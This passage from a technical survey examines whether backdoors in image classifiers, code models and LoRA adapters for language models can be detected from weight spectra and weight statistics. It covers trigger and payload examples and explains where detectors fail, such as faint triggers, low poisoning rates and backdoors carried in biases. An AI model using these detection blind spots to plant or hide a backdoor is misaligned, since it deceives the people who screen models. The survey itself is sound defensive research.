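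Staats and colleagues also checked what the outliers correspond to. They ran ordinary text through each model, recorded the inputs to a layer, and found the directions in which those inputs vary together. They then compared these directions with the layer's input singular vectors. In one BERT matrix, singular vectors outside the bulk had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some direction in the data, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. Singular vectors inside the bulk had much lower similarity. In Pythia, the singular vectors with the largest singular values had begun to align with the data after 1,000 training updates, less than 1% of the full run.

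Results from transformers also weakened the earlier view that only the top of the spectrum matters. Staats and colleagues deleted one tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia. In some feedforward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth hurt the model's text predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. Fine-tuning made the small values more important. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. This is a reason not to look for backdoors only at the top of the spectrum, though it doesn't establish that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning would sit at the bottom.

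### Why ordinary training creates spikes

The alignment with the data follows from how training changes a matrix. For a single training example, let x be the input to a layer and e the error signal, a vector that gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the outer product exᵀ, which has rank one. For a batch of B examples the gradient is the average

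G = (1/B)(e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_Bx_Bᵀ),

and the update subtracts a small multiple of G from the weights.

An average of many rank-one terms can have high rank. But suppose the inputs share a feature with direction f, so that xᵢ = aᵢf + rᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount of the feature in example i and rᵢ is everything else. In a vehicle classifier, f might represent large wheels. Examples with large wheels tend to need the same correction, a higher score for "truck", so their error signals point in similar directions. The terms aᵢeᵢfᵀ then add up, while the terms eᵢrᵢᵀ point in many directions and partly cancel. The average is therefore close to a rank-one matrix with f as its input direction and the shared correction as its output direction. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* proves a result of this kind for the first step.

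Over many updates, the feature grows faster than the noise. If each update adds the same amount along the feature, its strength after T updates is proportional to T. If the noise is independent from update to update, its total size grows only like √T, and so does the detection threshold it creates. The ratio of the feature's spike to that threshold therefore grows like √T until the network has learned the feature and the errors shrink. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) similarly describes a few eigenvalues separating from the bulk as learning progresses.

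The same algebra covers a backdoor if f is the direction that represents the trigger and the shared correction is the one that produces the payload. The update has the same form as in the example of wheels and trucks. One likely difference is frequency. If an eighth of the examples contain the trigger, as in Khilar's training sets, its term in the average has an eighth of the weight it would have if every example contained it. An ordinary feature that appears more often can therefore produce a stronger spike. This may be why the trigger direction in Zhong and Raghunathan's poisoned chat model ranked only twelfth.

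### Testing one model against the edge

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, counted the outliers in clean image classifiers. They estimated the noise level from the bulk, calculated the edge, added an allowance for random fluctuations and counted the singular values above the resulting threshold. Their goal was compression, but a defender would use the same procedure. They chose three architectures for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected the heavy-tailed hypothesis, which made a good fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law more likely.

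Every reported layer had at least 10 singular values above the cutoff. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the count was 226 or 260 out of 1,024, depending on how the bulk was fitted. A detector that flagged any model with an outlier would have flagged all of these clean networks, and one more outlier from a backdoor would hardly change a count of 226.

An outlier in a trained network is thus evidence of structure, usually learned, but not evidence that anyone planted it. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that an eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur edge could equally well be a learned feature or a planted backdoor, and that no general method distinguishes the two.

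A clean-looking spectrum doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, either. Thamm and colleagues trained one network so that its weights barely moved from their random starting values. Its spectrum remained almost exactly Marchenko–Pastur, and its singular vectors looked random. The network still classified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the same network trained normally and 10% for guessing. Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed every singular value at 1 throughout training, so that only the singular vectors could change. Their network reached 95.5% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.5% when the singular values could change too. If a network can learn nearly the whole task without any change in its singular values, it could presumably learn a backdoor that way too.

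### Other choices of null

The smallest change is to keep the Marchenko–Pastur shape but fit its scale to the bulk of the suspect matrix's singular values. One of the two methods that Nishikawa and colleagues compared uses only the middle 60% of the values, so that outliers don't distort the estimate. This assumes that the middle values are noise with a Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Fitting the scale corrects for a wrong noise level, but the test still flags every strong learned feature.

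The estimate of the scale can itself be wrong. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) tested 11 clean transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, they counted an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix. Their noise estimate treats the median squared singular value as the midpoint of the bulk. For a square noise matrix with its edge at 2, the midpoint of the squared values is 2, but the median is only 0.65. If the edge is then calculated with the standard formula, it is far too low, and about 31% of the singular values of pure noise exceed it, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096. Most of the reported outliers could therefore be noise.

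One of their deletion experiments is still informative. They removed 7,013 singular values below the cutoff from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, about a fifth of the total. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, the same as guessing. A cutoff that is too low strengthens this result, because the deleted values must have been well inside the bulk. It is therefore not safe to ignore a fitted bulk when looking for a backdoor.

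Shuffling gives an edge for the bulk without a formula. The defender randomly rearranges all the entries of the suspect matrix, which destroys most relations between rows and columns but keeps every individual value. The largest singular value of the shuffled copy serves as the edge. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new domains, uses a variant that takes the noise scale from a randomised copy and rescales the Marchenko–Pastur edge to match. Shuffling accounts for an unusual distribution of entries, but the test counts any structure that shuffling destroys as signal. Clean models still fail because this structure includes learned features. A clean matrix with one noisy row also fails, because shuffling scatters that row's large entries.

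Learned features can also hide a planted term. Suppose they add 2,000 to the noise's squared norm of 6,711 in the 4096 by 4096 example. Shuffling spreads this over all the entries and raises the estimated edge from 2.56 to 2.92. The test would then miss a planted spike of strength 1.92, which produces an outlier at 2.77. Comparison with the shuffled copy would also miss a backdoor confined to one huge entry, because shuffling moves the entry without changing its size. Outliers sometimes remain after shuffling, but these aren't specific to backdoors either. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds them in networks trained long past the point of good performance and treats them as a sign of overfitting.

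Subtracting a trusted base model removes the features the base had already learned, which neither fitting nor shuffling can do. A concentrated change can also produce the largest singular values of the weight difference even if it affects only small singular values of the full matrix. Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from their network whose weights had barely changed during training. The largest singular directions of the difference did not look random, although those of the full matrix did.

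In the same experiment, the gaps between the weight difference's singular values matched the random-matrix prediction, but the overall distribution of those values was not Marchenko–Pastur. The difference is therefore not simple noise plus a spike, and a detection threshold calculated for independent noise may be wrong for it. Subtracting the base weights also leaves the spikes from ordinary fine-tuning and removes any backdoor already in the base model.

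The most direct way to account for outliers produced by ordinary learning is to compare the suspect with a population of clean models, which have such outliers too. The defender checks whether the suspect's outliers are unusual for a clean model of its kind, and needs no formula for the spectrum. This comparison assumes that the clean models and the suspect, apart from any backdoor, come from the same distribution, which is hard to satisfy. Nishikawa and colleagues trained one network with batches of 64 images and another with batches of 256, at the same learning rate. Test accuracy was almost the same, 98.43% and 98.24%, but the smaller batches produced more outliers and much larger ones. Over a fixed number of passes through the data, the smaller batches also mean four times as many updates. A population trained with large batches could therefore make a clean small-batch model look poisoned.

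Starting values also matter. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the tail exponent after training correlated with the exponent before it. They also point out that a network with ReLU activations gives the same outputs if you multiply one layer's weights by any positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number. This works because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The rescaling changes the singular values, so comparing raw singular values across models is unreliable. A defender should at least measure each outlier relative to the bulk of its own matrix.

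The number of clean models limits how low a false positive rate a defender can justify. If a clean suspect comes from the same distribution as N clean models, its score exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/(N + 1). A 5% false positive rate therefore requires 19 clean models, and a 1% rate requires 99. Testing each matrix separately would raise the rate, as it does with the noise null, so the defender should combine the matrices into one score per model and compare it with the clean models' scores. This test will still miss a backdoor whose spikes are no stronger or more unusual than those of ordinary features.

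## Experiments on image and text classifiers

A defender can check a classifier without a second model by comparing the rows of its last layer, which has one row of weights per class. Most attacks on classifiers send every triggered input to a single target class. If the attack changes the target's row more than the others, the other rows can serve as the null distribution. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a detector that needs very little computation, and later researchers tested it on many more models. Other teams trained detectors on large collections of clean and poisoned networks. These trained detectors often score better, but it is harder to tell what their scores depend on.

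### An outlying row in the final layer

Let z be the vector of features that reaches the last layer. The layer computes Wz, a score for each class, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities p. A training step on one example adds

η(y − p)zᵀ

to W. Here η is the learning rate, and y is 1 at the example's label and 0 at every other class. Each row therefore moves towards the features of examples labelled with its class and away from the features of all other examples.

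To make a poisoned example, the attacker adds the trigger to an image of another class and labels it with the target class t. The trigger shifts the image's features from z to z + Δ, so a gradient step on this example adds the rank-one matrix η(y − p)(z + Δ)ᵀ to the weights. The entry of y − p for class t is always positive. If Δ is consistent across poisoned examples, the steps add up to roughly a rank-one change, as they would for any feature that many examples share. The output direction of this change lies mostly on class t, and its input direction combines the trigger's shift with the features of an average image.

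Fields and colleagues derived a simpler prediction from the same formula. Most image networks apply a ReLU before the last layer, so the features entering that layer are never negative. The weight row for an ordinary class gains positive multiples of features only from images of that class, while the target class's row gains them from poisoned images of every class. The target's row should therefore have the highest average weight.

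A test of row averages in effect searches for a rank-one change, without computing singular values. The defender guesses the change's two directions in advance, assuming a single class on the output side and all features equally on the input side. A correct guess makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the layer has 10 classes and 512 features, and its weights are independent noise with standard deviation τ. By the formula for the detection threshold, a spike needs a strength of about 8.5τ to produce an outlying singular value. A spike of only 5τ along the guessed directions would raise the target's row average by five standard deviations.

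Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding one outlier in a small sample, to test whether the highest average is unusually high. Q is the gap between the two highest values divided by the range of all the values. If five row averages are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 6, Q is 5/8, or 0.625. The defender can run the test without any other models because standard tables give the threshold above which the highest average counts as an outlier. For eight classes, it is 0.468 at 90% confidence.

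The main experiment used 676 models from TrojAI, 174 of them poisoned, and smaller experiments brought the total above 700. The attackers had poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data. Some triggers were solid-coloured polygons pasted onto the image. The test, with a threshold of 0.38, caught 98% of the models poisoned with these, at a false positive rate of 3.8%. Other triggers were Instagram-style filters that alter the whole image. The test caught 84% of the models poisoned with filters at a false positive rate of 9%, and 80% at 4%. The paper's main text also gives 98% for filters, but its table of error rates contradicts this, and Fields and colleagues give 85% on a conference poster.

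The weaker result for filters fits the derivation. A filter's effect depends on the image, so Δ varies more and the rank-one steps reinforce one another less. Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. The error rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the thresholds were set using the same models on which the rates were measured.

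Detection can fail without a reference model, as it did for a poisoned network that estimates people's ages. Fields and colleagues compared this network with a clean counterpart and found that the attack had raised the average of the target's row and lowered those of the other rows, as predicted. But the target's row happened to start with an unusually low average, so it did not stand out even after the increase.

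### Later tests of the signature

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Yu, Fang and colleagues tested the same statistic on 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean image classifiers, covering twelve architectures and ten kinds of attack. The statistic detected 64% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones, even though the researchers had tuned the threshold separately for each combination of architecture and data set.

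Results varied widely around the average. Among GoogLeNet models trained on German traffic signs, the test detected every poisoned model and flagged no clean ones. Among networks that classify handwritten digits, it detected 15% of the poisoned models and flagged 45% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. Fields and colleagues had perfectly separated 40 poisoned traffic-sign networks from 20 clean ones, but all the networks shared one architecture and all the triggers were small patches. Across six architectures and ten attacks on the same data set, the detection rate was 76% at a false positive rate of 9%.

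Yu and colleagues explain the failures with the condition that a backdoor has to meet. If wⱼ is the row for class j and bⱼ is its bias, a constant added to the score, a triggered image lands in class t when

(w_t − wⱼ)·z + (w_t − wⱼ)·Δ + (b_t − bⱼ) > 0 for every other class j.

Training can meet this condition in several ways. When the trigger shifts the features a lot, the target's row tends to grow along Δ and its average rises. When the shift is small, training may adjust a few entries of the row or raise the target's bias. In one ResNet-18 whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the image, the target had the largest bias but an ordinary row average. Biases are not part of the weight matrix, so testing its singular values cannot detect a change in them.

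Yu and colleagues built a broader detector for the same layer. It starts from twelve measures of each class, such as the mean, variance and length of its row, its bias, and its similarity to the other rows. Comparisons across classes bring the total to 62 measures, none of which is a singular value of the layer. The detector averages a selection of these measures into one score per class and flags a model if the pattern of its scores differs too much from the average clean model's. On the same 1,410 models, it caught 97% of the poisoned ones and flagged 2 of the 210 clean ones. On the full collection of 4,320 poisoned and 382 clean models, it caught the same share but flagged 16 clean ones, or 4.2%. It needs much more calibration than Dixon's Q, for which Yu and colleagues used another 160 clean and 864 poisoned models from the same four data sets.

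The signature has not carried over to language models of code. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), Hussain, Rabin and Alipour examined nine pretrained models that they had fine-tuned in earlier work to recognise vulnerable programs or duplicated code. The trigger was either a line of code that does nothing or a renamed variable. They plotted the distribution of weights in the two rows of the last layer and saw no shift in the row for the target class. They then froze all the pretrained weights, so only the last layer could learn the backdoor. The attack success rate still exceeded 60% for renamed variables, and the plots again showed no major shift.

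They suggest that large models spread the backdoor over more weights and that subtle triggers need smaller changes. Neither explanation fits the frozen models well, because there the last layer must contain the whole backdoor. The form of the test may matter more, because these models choose between two classes, which leaves no unaffected rows to compare with and makes Dixon's Q always equal 1. The derivation also assumes that features are never negative, but the features a transformer passes to its classifier usually take both signs, so a row can change a lot while its average stays the same.

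Low rank would not help detect a backdoor in this setting either. With two classes and softmax, the two entries of y − p are always equal and opposite, so every training step changes the layer's two rows by opposite amounts. Apart from effects such as weight decay, the total change to the layer therefore has rank one, whether or not the training data were poisoned.

### Filters and directions that carry the backdoor

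Some defenses for convolutional networks rank filters by their singular values. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights that produces one output channel. If you write its weights as a matrix, the largest singular value (the spectral norm) limits how strongly the filter's output can react to a change in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) proposes pruning the channels with the highest limits, which requires no data. The theory is that a channel that detects a trigger must react strongly to a small pattern.

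Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Datalimited Configuration*, added information from a few clean images. They first merge each filter with the normalisation step that follows it, because that step rescales the filter's output. The score of a filter is then

spectral norm × √(saliency / (correlation × activation)).

Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient for the filter's weights, activation is how strongly clean images activate the filter, and correlation is how closely the filter's activations follow those of other filters in the layer. A filter therefore scores high if it could react strongly and affects the loss, but clean images seldom activate it. The method prunes filters whose scores exceed the layer's average by a set number of standard deviations. With ten clean images, it cut the success rate of four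 attacks on a ResNet-18 by more than half, while accuracy on clean images fell by 3 to 7%.

These results give the low-rank hypothesis only limited support. A filter's largest singular value can be high because all its weights are large, even if the next singular value is nearly as high. Pruning removes the whole filter, so a drop in attack success doesn't show that the top singular direction carried the backdoor. Both methods also repair a model that the defender already distrusts. Finding filters whose largest singular value is well above the layer's average doesn't establish that a model is poisoned, because clean layers have such filters too.

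Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran a more precise test of mechanism. They used transformers that classify images, and they assumed full knowledge of the trigger. They ran pairs of images, with and without the trigger, through each model and averaged the difference in activations at a chosen layer. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction r. They then replaced the embedding matrix and the output matrices of every attention and feedforward layer with

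W − rrᵀW,

which stops these layers from writing anything along r. The part removed from each matrix has rank one. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one kind of attack that survived was a blended pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes.

A backdoor can therefore depend on one direction in the activations, even when it involves many layers, but finding that direction without the trigger is a separate problem. Karayalçin and colleagues designed a test that uses only the weights. They took each class's row c in the last layer, multiplied it by the output matrix W of each early layer, and counted the entries of cᵀW above a cutoff. They flagged the class with the highest count if it exceeded the second-highest by a large enough margin. A high count means that early layers add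 directly to the class's score, as a shortcut from trigger to target would.

This test easily found two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, one that warps the image slightly and one that reduces its range of colours. A third, which adds faint noise specific to each image, was often a borderline case. The test failed entirely on patch triggers, although deleting the single direction r had removed those backdoors too. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a subtle change spread over the whole image is detectable in every part of it, so early layers can pass the signal on immediately, whereas a patch requires detectors tied to a position.

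### Learning from collections of models

A defender with many models can learn what clean weights look like. Unnervik and Marcel (2022) did this for face recognition in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*. They fine-tuned 30 clean copies of one pretrained network and 22 poisoned copies, in which a trigger made one person pass for another. Using only 18 of the clean copies, they collected all rows and columns of the last linear layer, compressed them with principal component analysis, and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions. They treated a network as suspicious if its rows or columns were improbable under this mixture. The AUC was 1.0 on the 22 poisoned networks and the remaining 12 clean ones.

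The result is less general than the score suggests. The best mixture had exactly as many components as the layer had rows or columns. Each component therefore probably describes one particular row or column, which ended up in nearly the same place in every run because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from different random starts would not line up like this. Training of the poisoned networks also gave extra weight to errors on the impostor and the victim, roles that don't exist in a clean run, so part of the difference may come from that weighting. With only 12 clean test networks, an actual false positive rate of 22% would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty.

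Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used labelled collections that included poisoned models. They treated every weight of a network as a separate feature and tried to separate clean from poisoned networks with a plane. Their detector computes

1 / (1 + e^−(a·T + b)),

where T is the list of a network's weights, and logistic regression finds the coefficients a and the constant b. A network has millions of weights and the training collections had at most a few hundred models, so most of the work lies in choosing and preparing the features:

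1. Subtract the weights of a common reference model from each network, if all of them started from one.
2. Divide each tensor (a layer's block of weights) by its standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned networks on held-out training models.
4. Within these, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose own AUC is furthest from 0.5.

Subtraction alone can't make the classes more separable, because it shifts every network by the same amount. It helps when combined with the second step, which then rescales the changes made by fine-tuning instead of the much larger original weights. On a TrojAI round of question-answering models, adding subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

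Networks trained from random starts have no common reference, and the weight at a given position in one network also has no particular relation to the weight at that position in another. This is because you can reorder a layer's hidden neurons, along with the matching weights in the next layer, without changing what the network computes. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted all the values in each tensor from lowest to highest. On models from a 2022 competition, all trained from random starts, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers. Sorting usually did not help with fine-tuned models, whose neurons mostly keep their places, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on fine-tuned ResNets.

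The TrojAI programme tested this detector and several others on models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe another approach, in which a team summarised each tensor with statistics such as its mean, extremes, norms and largest singular values, and gave these to a standard classifier such as a random forest. A convolutional layer's weights are four-dimensional, so the team had to flatten them into a matrix before computing singular values. The choice of flattening changes the singular values but not the simpler statistics. The table gives the AUC of the two approaches by round, and the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list.

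| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Summary statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
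| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

Most of these scores are high, and Huster and colleagues used one configuration in every round while their competitors adapted their methods to each round. Weights therefore often contain enough information to tell poisoned models from clean ones of the same kind, which supports the first of the three claims about backdoors. The second claim, that the difference is a low-rank outlier, needs evidence about which features produced the scores.

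### What the trained detectors measure

Sorting provides the clearest evidence. Consider these two matrices:

```
| 1  1 |        | 1  0 |
| 0  0 |        | 0  1 |
```

The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]] has rank one and a largest singular value of √2, or about 1.41, while the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] has two singular values of 1. Sorting the entries of either matrix gives the same list, 0, 0, 1, 1, because sorting discards the relations between rows and columns. A classifier that reaches an AUC of 0.87 to 1.0 on sorted weights is therefore using the distribution of individual values. A planted low-rank term could have changed that distribution, since a strong term in a few entries produces extreme weights, but the detector would respond the same way if those values were scattered at random. Huster and colleagues also tried singular vectors to get around the problem of neuron order, but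 these did not reliably do better than sorting.

The hypothesis was that poisoned networks would have larger norms, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, so an unusually large singular value should increase it. In the ResNets of round 11, the average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a single cutoff did no better than guessing. A random forest that used the norm of every tensor classified 64% of models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about poisoning, but not as the simple increase that the hypothesis predicted.

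Another TrojAI team built a detector that used histograms of the singular values and of the weights. On the same round of image classifiers, it reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.99 for the linear classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the histogram detector also ignored the order of the layers, which Reese and colleagues mention as a possible weakness. On a round of PDF malware detectors, a version that learned from the raw weight matrices scored 0.80, and the histogram version scored 0.67.

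The scores for summary statistics reflect all the features together, so they can't be credited to the singular values alone. Running times suggest that singular values played a small part in most rounds. The detector usually evaluated all the models in a round in under an hour, but round 13 took 34 hours, which Reese and colleagues attribute to a larger set of features and to the singular values of many tensors. The detector's AUC in that round was 0.75, its second lowest.

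In Round 13, the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, and the linear classifier fell to 0.52. The entry that scored 0.93 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave. The new triggers alone may not explain the linear classifier's failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on sorted weights with one trigger reached AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0 on networks with the other. But all of these networks came from one training procedure, so the detector may have learned only how poisoning changes weights under that procedure, which would be of little use for a model from an unknown source.

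The labelled models must also match the suspect model's architecture, and Huster and colleagues found that they generally needed about 50 of them. An early language round had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting detectors performed poorly. When they added more training models, the average AUC reached 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection was worse for RoBERTa than for two less complex models.

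Reese and colleagues saw a similar decline when one team enlarged the network but kept the data set and trigger fixed. They conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and is significantly weaker on large, complex architectures. The decline fits their argument that spare capacity hides a backdoor, but they warn that the comparison is confounded because larger models supply more features, so a classifier trained on the same number of examples overfits more easily.

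The theory of spikes suggests that matrix size affects some statistics more than others. If the noise variance of each weight is 1/m in a matrix with m columns, the detection threshold depends on the matrix's shape but not on its size. A spike of fixed strength above the threshold therefore produces an outlier in a large matrix as well as in a small one, although its share of the squared norm shrinks. As the matrix grows, the spike becomes harder to detect from norms and averages, but the top singular value can still reveal it. If the backdoor instead spreads over more layers as the network grows, the spike in each matrix weakens and eventually falls below the threshold, so the top singular values no longer reveal it either. Reese and colleagues' detector combined all these statistics, so the decline they report could come from either effect or from overfitting.

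## Experiments on low-rank adapters for language models

An adapter file consists of the weight change itself, so a defender doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find it. However, this change is low-rank whether or not it contains a backdoor, so low rank alone can't be a warning sign. Several researchers have trained classifiers to find subtler differences between poisoned and clean adapters. These classifiers are nearly perfect on adapters made the same way as their training examples, but many fail when the base model, the training method or the attack changes.

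### How an adapter stores its weight change

Let W₀ be a matrix of the base model with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The output for an input x becomes

y = W₀x + BAx.

The product BA is the weight change. The person training the adapter chooses its rank, r, which is commonly 8, 16 or 32. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

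BA is a sum of 16 outer products, each of a column of B and the matching row of A, so it has at most 16 nonzero singular values and the other 4,080 are exactly zero. The detection threshold for noisy matrices doesn't apply because BA has no bulk. A clean adapter also has up to 16 nonzero singular values, so the defender has to determine whether a poisoned adapter's singular values or singular vectors differ from a clean adapter's. There is no formula for the null distribution, so the defender has to estimate it from a collection of clean adapters.

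The singular values are cheap to compute. You can write B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one, and each R is a 16 by 16 matrix. Then

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ changes directions but not stretch factors, so the nonzero singular values of BA are those of the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ.

A detector should measure the product BA rather than B and A separately. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged, but it changes any statistic that compares the sizes of B and A.

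### Five statistics for each attention matrix

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested adapters of rank 16 on three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The adapters modify the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of layer 21. For each matrix, the detector computes five statistics of BA:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
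- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in that sum
- the kurtosis of the entries of BA, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Concentration and entropy depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values. If the values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.21. If they are 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the concentration rises to 0.67 and the entropy falls to 0.98, even though the largest singular value is half as big.

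Logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into one score. The 400 clean adapters for calibration came from eight datasets of instructions, reasoning problems, questions, code and film reviews. The trigger was the rare token "cf" in half of the 100 poisoned adapters and the phrase "Important update:" in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. For each model, the detector correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), reported 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% for Llama alone.

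The test was easier than screening unknown adapters. Its poisoned adapters had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as those used for calibration, and its clean adapters were trained on four of the eight datasets used for calibration. If the adapters modify only layer 21, as the set-up description implies, the whole backdoor is also contained in the four matrices that the detector examines. The description gives the tasks of the clean adapters but not those of the poisoned ones, so a difference in task may also have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

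### What separates the two groups

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also measured how well each statistic works alone. The table gives each statistic's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
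| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

They scored each statistic in whichever direction worked better, so a useless one would score about 0.53 here instead of 0.50. The largest singular value does not score much higher than that. A defender who looked for one unusually large singular value would miss most of the poisoned adapters or flag many clean ones.

Concentration and entropy do better because the top singular value tends to make up a larger share of the total in poisoned adapters. This supports a modest version of the low-rank hypothesis, in which the top direction is unusually strong relative to the rest of the same adapter.

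The best single statistic, the kurtosis in Llama, does not depend on the singular values alone. Consider these two matrices:

```
| 1  0 |        | 0.5  0.5 |
| 0  0 |        | 0.5  0.5 |
```

Two 2×2 matrices can both have singular values of 1 and 0 even though one has a single large entry and the other has four equal entries, so kurtosis can differ between adapters with identical spectra. The 100% accuracy shows that poisoned adapters differ from clean ones in this collection, but not that the difference is a low-rank outlier.

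Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also examined whether the top output direction of each Llama adapter's attention-output matrix points towards the payload, "HACKED". They listed the 20 tokens the direction favours most and recorded the rank of a payload token, or 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. The top direction therefore often points towards the payload in heavily poisoned adapters but rarely does at 1% poisoning, although the detector caught those adapters too. The researchers did not delete the direction to see whether the attack still worked, so its role in the backdoor is unproven.

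They also cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), in which Luong and Chen link the persistence and removal of backdoors in adapters to the strength and alignment of the singular directions. The largest singular value was among the weakest clues here, so strength may matter more for removing a backdoor than for detecting one.

### Attacks missing from the training set

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built PADBench, a much larger collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters for several base models, with ranks from 8 to 2,048. Their detector runs a small convolutional network on the complete weight changes. For Llama 2 7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about a billion numbers. When the training and test adapters shared a dataset and an attack, accuracy was at least 98%.

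They then trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another. Four attacks used AG News, a dataset of news articles, and made the model classify articles as "World". One inserted a rare word, another inserted a fixed sentence, a third paraphrased the text into a particular grammatical form, and the fourth rewrote it in a biblical style. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. The AUCs were higher, between 0.66 and 0.99 across all 12. The detector often still gave poisoned adapters higher scores than clean ones, but the threshold set on the first attack did not separate the two groups well on the second.

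Training on three attacks at once improved accuracy on the fourth. With a modified training objective and an average of three networks, that accuracy rose to between 90% and 95%, and the average AUC was 0.96.

This detector takes raw weights as input, so its success doesn't show that singular values matter. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Z-PEFT*, using the same collection. They computed the singular values of each attention head, a block of rows in an attention matrix that operates in parallel with the others. They then summarised each head's singular values with 16 numbers, including the eight largest values, the norm, the concentration and the entropy. Across all layers and heads of Llama 2 7B, this gives about 49,000 features for a logistic regression. The regression's average AUC on an attack missing from the training set was 0.94.

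Pitzalis and colleagues report an average of only 0.84 for the PEFTGuard detector in this test, but they limited its training to 24 hours. Sun and colleagues obtained 0.96 on the same four attacks, which suggests that raw weights work about as well as spectra.

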